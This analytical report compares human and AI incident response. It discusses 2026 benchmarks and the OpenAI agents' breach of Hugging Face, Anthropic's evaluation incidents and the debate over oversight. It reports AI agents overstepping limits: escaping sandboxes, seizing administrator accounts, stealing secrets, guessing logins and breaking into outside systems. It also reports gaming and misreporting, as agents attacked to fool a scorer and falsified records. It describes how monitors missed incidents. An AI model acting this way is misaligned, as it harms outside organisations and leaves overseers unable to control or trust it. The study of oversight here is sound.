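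An agent can name the right component without understanding the failure. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 investigations by agents running on two models from early 2026. Even when the agents correctly identified where a fault began, they were worse at working out how it had spread from one service to the next than at identifying which services it had reached. They were also less accurate when the chain of causes was longer. In one case, an agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its measurements, then went back and blamed a service that was only affected by the fault.

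This weakness matters most for failures that arise from unexpected combinations. To explain the wrong invoices, an agent would have to trace them to the billing program, then to the missing log lines, and then to the agent that had shortened the logs to save space. If it stopped at the billing program, it might change the one component that was working as designed.

An agent that has fully explained a failure must still choose a repair. Fu and colleagues cite another 2026 test, R2Act, in which models proposed an invalid repair 40% to 62% of the time even after diagnosing the incident correctly.

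### Using Claude to keep Claude running

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie described how he uses Claude during real incidents. Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer whose job is to keep Claude available, called it superhuman at gathering evidence because it can search thousands of log lines at once and never gets bored. He now often asks Claude before he opens his monitoring screens. But he said it can't yet replace the engineers on call, and pointed out that his team was still hiring.

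Palcuie's best example comes from New Year's Eve, when users of one Claude model began to get errors. Claude found the faulty code within seconds and kept looking. Each failing request contained exactly 22 images, and about 200 accounts had started sending them at roughly the same time. Claude traced these accounts to a batch of about 4,000 that someone had created together, most of which had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and wouldn't have called in the abuse team.

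Claude did worse on a failure that Palcuie knows well. As a model writes an answer, it caches its intermediate work to avoid reprocessing all the text for each new word. If the servers lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of prompts to process doubles when the errors appear. Every time he showed Claude such a graph, it told him that demand had risen and he needed more servers. He had corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this failure to Claude's instructions, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in other situations.

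Claude noticed a pattern that an experienced engineer would have missed, but it kept misreading a failure that Palcuie recognised at a glance. This doesn't fit the idea that machines handle routine failures while people handle new ones. Palcuie's advantage was his experience of that system, as Klein's model of expert decisions would predict. He may have less of an advantage in a failure he has never seen, and he admitted that people jump to conclusions too, for example by blaming the latest software update. One engineer's stories can't show how often Claude makes such catches or mistakes, and these involve models from early 2026 or before. They do suggest that a new engineer should be careful about accepting Claude's diagnosis. Palcuie thought a newcomer would immediately believe Claude when it mistook the lost cache for a shortage of servers.

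### Are human database administrators really five times better?

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on 106 problems created in working copies of PostgreSQL, a popular database program. A repair had to solve the problem without breaking safety rules. Human database administrators succeeded on 93.4% of the problems, while the best of eight automated systems succeeded on 17.9%.

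Each automated system tried each scenario only once, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Unsafe repairs explain part of it. Across all eight systems, 19.6% of attempts fixed the problem but only 12.4% did so safely, so more than a third of the working repairs broke a safety rule. The systems safely fixed 19.6% of the easy scenarios but only 7.6% of the hard ones.

It is less certain what the gap shows about people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to measure human performance more rigorously and describe it more openly before anyone can make meaningful comparisons with AI. In this case, the important details are the number of administrators, their experience, the time they had and whether they used the same tools as the agents. Someone who had plenty of time, or had seen similar scenarios before, would have an advantage unrelated to improvising.

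Even under identical conditions, the result would mainly show that professionals are good at their own jobs. An experienced administrator has probably seen many blocked transactions and badly chosen settings, so a problem that is new to the test may be familiar to her. AI systems have also changed since the study appeared in July 2026, and its two specialised database agents ran on GPT-5.5.

A later, similar test, *DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 454 problems in two database programs, including some problems reconstructed from a company's incident records. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 56.24 out of 100, while the next best model scored 44.92. The test did not include any Claude or Gemini models.

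Seventy per cent of this score depends on how fast the database runs after the repair, and the rest on how another AI model rates the agent's written report, so it isn't a success rate either. An agent that returned the database to its normal speed would get 80 of 100 points for the repair, because the other 20 are for making it faster than normal. With a perfect report, its total score would be 86. The researchers also chose problems that an agent running on an older model, o3, had handled badly, so the test is harder than typical work.

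Zhao and colleagues didn't score people on the same problems, but they asked a database administrator to comment on one of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Other programs kept sending bulk updates that slowed the database down. The agent disconnected them, they reconnected, and it disconnected them again. The administrator advised finding the source of the updates and limiting them there, and warned that disconnecting programs could interrupt work that somebody needed.

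### Tests of truly unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests people and AI on tasks that are new to both. It consists of small computer games without instructions. Players must work out the controls, rules and aim of each game by trial and error, and they score higher if they waste fewer moves. At release, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

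Experimenting in a game is also safe, since a bad move only loses points, but the engineer who gets the call at 2:40 can't try every command to see what it does. A responder may therefore need caution and a general knowledge of how servers fail, as well as skill at exploring an unfamiliar game.

The repair tests come closer to real work, but they mix familiar and unfamiliar faults. Fu and colleagues planted new faults in their applications so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers, and Tian and colleagues drew theirs from a catalogue of 700. Nearly all would belong to a type that an experienced engineer knows, such as a wrong setting or a faulty update. A model could score well because it knows the usual remedies, or poorly because it has tight permissions or a short time limit.

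To test whether people or AI agents improvise better, researchers would have to separate the faults that a known remedy fixes from those it doesn't, and give people and agents the same information, permissions and time. They could remove the known remedy in half the trials, as Mendonça and colleagues did with planned resources in a simulated ship fire. DBA-Bench compares AI systems with people but doesn't separate its faults this way. Incident-Arena, SRE-Marathon and DiagDBench compare AI systems only with other automated methods.

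The researchers did encounter some novel failures, but the agents caused them. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own commands on the computer that graded it. Kaya and colleagues expected that agents with restricted access might steal an administrator's password, so they hid one in the database and designed a task that would tempt agents to use it. No agent found the password in 288 trials of that task, but in 127 of them the agents tried to guess an administrator's login. In other tasks, which weren't meant to test for this, agents did find the password and used it 24 times. The database's access rules blocked every guessed login, although the researchers hadn't predicted the guessing, but the rules couldn't stop an agent that had the real password.

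## How did overseers respond when AI agents failed in unforeseen ways?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into real organisations too.

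Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a minute-by-minute timeline. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover OpenAI's response, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence of what its staff knew and decided.

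### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment, without the safeguards it uses in its public products, to see the limits of what its models could do.

The trouble had started in May, during training, when some agents couldn't finish their tasks because they lacked access to a file they needed. They began leaving notes for other agents in a shared repository that was only meant to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the repository this way, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI's staff that on 11 June the company began training a new, unusually persistent model with access to the same repository.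 That model later led the attack.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym and discovered that the agents were using the repository as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the repository offline. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw and had a rebuilt repository running by 1:16 a.m. on 6 July (all times UTC). The repair was quick, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or of how much the agents' communication mattered. The on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Testing resumed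 on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

The responders had treated the problem as an ordinary break-in, where closing the hole and changing the passwords is usually the right response. But the attackers were still working inside the company, on tasks that some of them couldn't solve, and had plenty of time to look for another hole. As at Three Mile Island, people in the organisation had much of the important information, but it didn't reach those who needed it.

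The decision of 27 June looks worse now than it would have at the time. Staff expect hacking during a hacking test, and to judge them fairly we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes how staff handled the warnings, which seems right for this period. The monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and both times people investigated but misjudged what they found.

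### Two companies investigate the same attack

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's internal systems at 4:38 a.m. on Saturday 11 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own timeline, in which the last action it could recover was at 2:14 p.m. that day. The agents had therefore been inside for about 58 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

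OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. At 12:03 p.m. on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's infrastructure that day, partly by using material left behind by earlier agents, whose damage nobody had noticed.

Staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m., more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved its exercise the way the test's designers had intended.

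OpenAI's responders connected the two events on 20 July, after asking Hugging Face to cancel Hugging Face credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's repository in its own investigation. Willison points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request.

The shutdown took much longer than the first stop. On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

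How long OpenAI took to detect the failure depends on which failure we count from. OpenAI learned about the breach of Hugging Face nine days after it began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as a week, which is about right if we count from the end of the attack. If the failure was agents getting around their restrictions, OpenAI's staff had known about some of it since late May but took longer to understand what it meant.

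### What people and AI did at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts and pick out the serious ones. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system raised the alarm by connecting several signals. However, the alarm came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack as it happened, but the alerts weren't rated severe enough and so were never connected. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have added to the delay.

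People then cut off the agents, cancelled credentials and rebuilt the affected systems. While stopping the intrusion, they also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

Nobody could read that many actions quickly, so the responders asked commercial AI models to analyse them. The models refused much of the work because their safety rules couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A simple search of the logs had found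 only a quarter of the secrets that the model helped recover.

This was the simplest kind of improvisation, substituting one resource for another. It worked because a suitable model already existed and Hugging Face had the computers and skills to run it. The choice also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, which was an unplanned benefit. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one, which would save them from improvising this step. Rob T. Lee, who helped to write a review of the incident for security chiefs, gives the same advice in an article for SANS, a security training organisation.

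AI therefore did most of the detection and analysis, while people decided what to do and got around the refusals by switching models. The incident doesn't show whether an AI agent would have thought of switching, because nobody asked one to find a way around the refusals.

### Did the response limit the damage?

Hugging Face contained the attack and repaired its systems. Lee says its staff rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because they couldn't tell test code the agents had left behind from real tools for hiding an intruder. The company found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and hadn't altered any public models.

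But the response came too late to contribute much to this. According to noze, the agents carried out 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and only 1,130 on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut them off. About 94% of all the recovered actions took place before that day. METR also found that many agents stopped early on 12 July, but couldn't establish why.

The agents' aims seem to have mattered more. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They were looking for information about their test, and damaging servers would not have helped them find it. Agents trying to delete data would have had more than two days to do it, and Hugging Face would have had to rely on its backups.

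OpenAI's response was less successful. Its staff eventually stopped the agents, but Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI's alert. The alert did let OpenAI stop the second round of break-ins, on its own infrastructure, within a day.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI has since changed how it monitors tests and who must act on an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI now uses other AI models to read the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

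Under the new rules, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to end it automatically if nobody answers the page.

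On 19 July, a similar rule would have required staff to pause the tests by 12:33, half an hour after they received the alert. The agents read the 956 secrets more than two hours later, at 2:43 p.m., so a pause would have made a large difference. But it was doubtful at the time that staff could have found and stopped all the right tests in half an hour. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every test of a given type across the company.

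The rule also changes what responders need to know. Knight Capital's technicians kept their system running while they looked for the fault, and nobody had told them when to disconnect it. OpenAI's staff must now stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong, so they can act without understanding the failure. Pausing a test usually does little harm compared with halting a stock market, so the company can tolerate many false alarms. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

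The rule helps most when responders are unsure, but on 27 June they seem to have been sure, since they had found the cause of the scan and didn't think it was dangerous. Strictly, the new rule would have required a pause because the scan was real, but someone who expects agents to attack things in a hacking test could still dismiss such an alert as a false alarm. OpenAI plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a test, which incident command would also settle in advance.

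OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. That may well be true, but OpenAI concluded this after spending about five weeks finding out exactly what the agents had done. A monitor's performance on a known attack is weak evidence of how it would do on the next one. Even a correct page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had already received such a page two weeks before the breach.

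Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators, complained that the AI analysis of the agents' records was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that monitoring chains of thought may not work very well. This is only indirect evidence, because working out how hundreds of agents collaborated is much harder than noticing that one of them is attacking a website. Anthropic has since provided a more direct test.

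### Anthropic's search through its own records

Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the incidents between April and July. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

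Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes a much larger search that followed. A first scan of some 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

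Each test run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to intervene. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. By the time Anthropic discovered the incidents, it could only notify the organisations affected and try to prevent a repeat. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and its outside hacking tests of unreleased models.

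Anthropic's first diagnosis was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In July, the company treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. Its staff had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Disconnecting the test from the internet would fix the operational failure but not the recklessness.

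Anthropic then checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But those that read chains of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of its actions may therefore fail when people most need it, which is when the model is mistaken or misleading.

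In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

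Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A false tip is easy to correct if someone calls the police the same day, but after two months detectives might already have spent time on it, so even a small failure can become irreversible.

| Failure | When it happened | When overseers found out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
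| Breach of Hugging Face, as seen by Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 13 July | 58 hours at most |
| The same breach, as seen by OpenAI | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude's false police tip | July | About two months later | 2 months, including reporting |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April to July | Late July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 7 months |

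Hugging Face, the victim, had by far the shortest delay. It was defending its own systems, while the developers had to spot trouble among a huge number of test runs that they expected either to be harmless or to look like hacking.

### What had anyone foreseen?

AI companies had foreseen this kind of failure. OpenAI ran its tests in a closed environment because models might try to reach outside it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in the study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that agents might operate inside AI companies without authorisation. In April, a Claude model escaped from a test environment, as Anthropic had told it to, and a researcher found out from the model's unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

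Nobody seems to have described anything like the Hugging Face attack before it happened. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, knew the basic facts from OpenAI's announcement when she started work, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she still had badly wrong. She hadn't expected so many agents, so much communication between them, or such elaborate attempts to falsify records of what they had done. She also hadn't expected some agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and she was mistaken about why they attacked.

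OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. To predict the attack in detail, someone would have had to imagine hundreds of agents breaking into another company to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

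The incident as a whole was novel, but OpenAI didn't need to predict all of it. By 27 June, before the breach, its staff knew that the agents were communicating and moving around the network in ways nobody had intended. Stopping the test then would have prevented this attack.

Anthropic says its testing "did not anticipate" its own incidents either. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted targets. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If those rates are a fair guide, running the test even a few times would probably have revealed the failure, so the difficult part was thinking of the test.

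Outside reviewers face a similar problem. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR finished the review in March, two months after an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems and five months before anyone found out. The reviewers couldn't consider an incident that Anthropic hadn't noticed, so slow detection makes it harder to predict failures as well as to respond to them.

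METR published another review on 20 October, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

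METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If so, the number of incidents Anthropic has found may not reflect how many have happened. If people are safe mainly because the models can't yet cause much worse harm, each more capable model will need a new assessment.

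## Should oversight be built around human response?

Even if people are better at responding to new failures than at predicting them, that alone isn't enough reason for a company to put them in charge of responding. The company also needs to know how well AI does both jobs, and how much of its engineers' and agents' time it can spare for each.

### Who should do which job?

Imagine that 100 of the changes the server company plans each year would cause a failure, and that it also has 100 incidents from other causes. Someone has to review the changes before they go live, and someone has to contain the incidents. The company can give one job to its engineers and the other to an AI system, and it has two systems to choose from. With invented success rates, the choice might look like this:

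| | Dangerous changes spotted in advance | Incidents contained |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20% | 60% |
| System A | 50% | 70% |
| System B | 25% | 90% |

If the company buys System A, the system should review changes and the engineers should handle incidents. Together they will prevent 50 failures and contain 60, for a total of 110, compared with 90 if they swap jobs. System A is better than the engineers at both jobs, but its lead is much larger in reviewing changes. If the company buys System B, the engineers should review changes and the system should handle incidents. They will then prevent 20 failures and contain 90, which also totals 110, compared with 85 if they swap jobs.

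The engineers' abilities are the same in both cases, and they are three times as good at responding to failures as at predicting them. Their comparative advantage changes only because the AI's abilities do. A real company would need all four numbers to decide, and the repair tests of 2026 provide at most two of them. It would also have to value preventing a failure more than containing one, because a contained failure has usually done some damage already.

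Comparative advantage matters only while AI is scarce. If the company can run enough copies of System A to do both jobs, it will prevent or contain 120 failures, more than if it left either job to the engineers alone. This argument for human responders gets weaker as AI becomes cheaper.

The engineers could still be useful as a second check, as long as they don't make the same mistakes as the AI. System B fails to contain 10 incidents in 100. If the engineers could also contain 60% of those, the company would contain 96 in total. But they may contain fewer, because incidents that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people.

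Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this overlap. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use it and, once per session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 commands that the check let through, the testers refused only six. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Adding people to the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

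People are probably more useful as a second check if they look at different evidence. An engineer who phones a customer about a strange invoice may learn something that isn't in any log.

Another reason to involve people doesn't depend on their success rates. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that human oversight preserves accountability and human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. Suppose customer data is leaking in the week before Christmas, and the company must either close its online shop or keep selling while it looks for the leak. An AI might estimate the costs better than the managers, but somebody has to decide how much risk to impose on the customers and answer to them afterwards. That person doesn't also have to repair the leak.

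### When is a faster response worth paying for?

A company also has to divide its budget between preventing failures and responding to them. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let F be the number of failures a year if nobody tried to prevent any, and b the share that the company blocks in advance. A failure that gets through costs a small amount, s, if someone contains it in time, and a larger amount, c, if nobody does. The chance of containing it in time is p, which is the probability that the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time to the point of no return. The expected loss per year is then:

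F × (1 − b) × [p × s + (1 − p) × c]

If the server company's agent puts wrong prices on invoices, staff have ten days to correct them before the invoices go out. If it sends customers' private records to a public website, strangers start copying them within a minute. All the figures are invented.

| | Wrong prices | Leaked records |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year without prevention (F) | 20 | 2 |
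| Share blocked in advance (b) | 50% | 50% |
| Time to the point of no return | 10 days | 1 minute |
| Chance of containing it in time (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Cost if contained in time (s) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost if not (c) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$48,000** | **$475,000** |
| Expected loss if the company blocks 60% in advance | $38,400 | $380,000 |
| Expected loss if people respond faster | $19,500 | $470,000 |

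For the wrong prices, I assume in the last row that a daily check raises p from 80% to 95%. This saves $28,500 a year, about three times what the extra prevention saves. For the leaked records, engineers who respond twice as fast still need several minutes, so p rises only from 5% to 6%. That saves about $5,000, while the extra prevention saves $95,000.

An automatic stop can do much better against the leak. If a rule cuts the agent's connection as soon as it starts sending customer records outside the company, and its success rate raises p to 80%, the expected loss falls to about $101,000. Whoever writes the rule has to foresee that records might leave the company, but not which website they would go to or why.

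The model treats prevention and response as independent, but they may not be. If blocking 60% of the wrong prices left the engineers so out of practice that p fell from 80% to 70%, the expected loss would be $53,600, more than the original $48,000. The size of that fall is a guess, but the example illustrates Wildavsky's worry that successful prevention deprives people of practice.

Estimating b for novel failures is also hard, because nobody can count the ones they haven't thought of. A company can still block some of them with general restrictions. If the agent has no internet connection, it can't leak records online, even in ways the engineers failed to imagine.

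Finally, an average is useful only to someone who survives long enough for the losses to average out. A company can absorb wrong invoices year after year, but if c is the end of the company, it can't learn from the failure.

### What if there is no second attempt?

In the main dispute about building AI policy around response, Wildavsky's followers think people become safer by making mistakes and correcting them, while their opponents think some AI failures would leave nobody able to correct anything.

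Wildavsky faced a similar objection in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island seemed to refute his view that avoiding every risk is itself dangerous. In a letter dated four days after the accident began, he replied that people who aren't allowed to act until they are sure of the outcome can't do anything new (Wildavsky, 1979, in *Trial Without Error*). He argued that the possible harms are endless, and that trying to guard against all of them concentrates decisions in large organisations, whose uniform response is likely to be late and wrong. Fewer things would go wrong, but a surprise would more likely be catastrophic.

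But Wildavsky didn't want to rely on resilience alone, because he said that would overload people's ability to respond. He wanted society to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they arose. An AI that could kill or permanently overpower people would surely be among the most dangerous, if it is a realistic possibility.

Some of his followers go further. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, uses his ideas to criticise a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It argues that a system can't adapt to new dangers if its parts never face any risk, and concludes that open-source AI is essential to safety. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so an open-source release is irreversible.

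Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for resilience in AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They agree with Marchant and Stevens that AI's risks are too hard to identify before people use it, so policies that rely on identifying them in advance suit AI badly. They also reject attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to base it on. Instead, they want governments to act now to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks.

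Narayanan and Kapoor sort these actions into four groups. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, for example by requiring transparency from developers and hiring more technical experts in government. The third includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They think these three groups would help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes releasing open models and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would take these actions cautiously and be ready to change course.

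Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, objects that trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Scientists usually get their first theory wrong and try again. He argues that an AI would need to have the right aims the first time it was able to kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems wouldn't prove that it had them, because those systems were never able to do so.

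Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't give a new system important decisions until it has done well on smaller ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. On this view, early and harmless failures should reveal which systems are dangerous.

The obvious difficulty is that an AI could conceal a failure. It might behave well while it is weak or under test, and so pass every smaller trial, then act on different aims once it has enough power. In the loss model, the detection delay would last until the point of no return, so p would be close to zero however quickly people responded.

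Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. They point out that defenders can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. They want several layers of defence outside the model, such as better-protected computer networks, which would work whatever the model's aims were. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such controls are enough if the AI's own aims are wrong. It also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that advanced AI will spread slowly, which matters because slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures.

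The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, OpenAI's agents failed in tests before they did anything worse, and the damage was repairable. But OpenAI didn't shut the system down immediately, which is what the owners of the paperclip robot are supposed to do. Its staff saw the warning signs, yet the tests went on for weeks. Some of the agents also falsified records of what they had done, and at Anthropic, monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident. So even imperfect deception can cause a long delay in responding.

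Yudkowsky's argument seems right about any failure that fits his description, because nobody can respond once it is over. But the argument doesn't show how likely such failures are, and it doesn't make them easier to predict. Wildavsky would point out that if learning from experience is too dangerous, predictions have to rest on theory alone. People who disagree about the likelihood can still agree on measures that would help whether or not such failures are likely, including most of those in Narayanan and Kapoor's first three groups. They can also agree to treat actions that can be undone differently from those that can't.

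Few actions that agents take today seem irreversible. In a sample of about a million actions by agents running on Claude, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, as impossible to undo. If the server company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, about eight would be irreversible at that rate, and an engineer could examine those eight properly but not all 1,000. However, Claude classified the actions one at a time, which could miss irreversible harm from a series of reversible steps.

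### Approval before each action

People and machines can share the oversight of a running agent in three main ways. A person can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or let an automatic rule stop it and then work out what happened. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's freedom to act is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be tightly restricted.

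People soon stop trying to predict the consequences of hundreds of small actions, so approving each one is less safe than it looks, even though nothing happens until a person agrees. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and might have taken more care with their own files.

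Real users don't seem much more careful. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans are much easier to judge than single commands, and there are far fewer of them to read.

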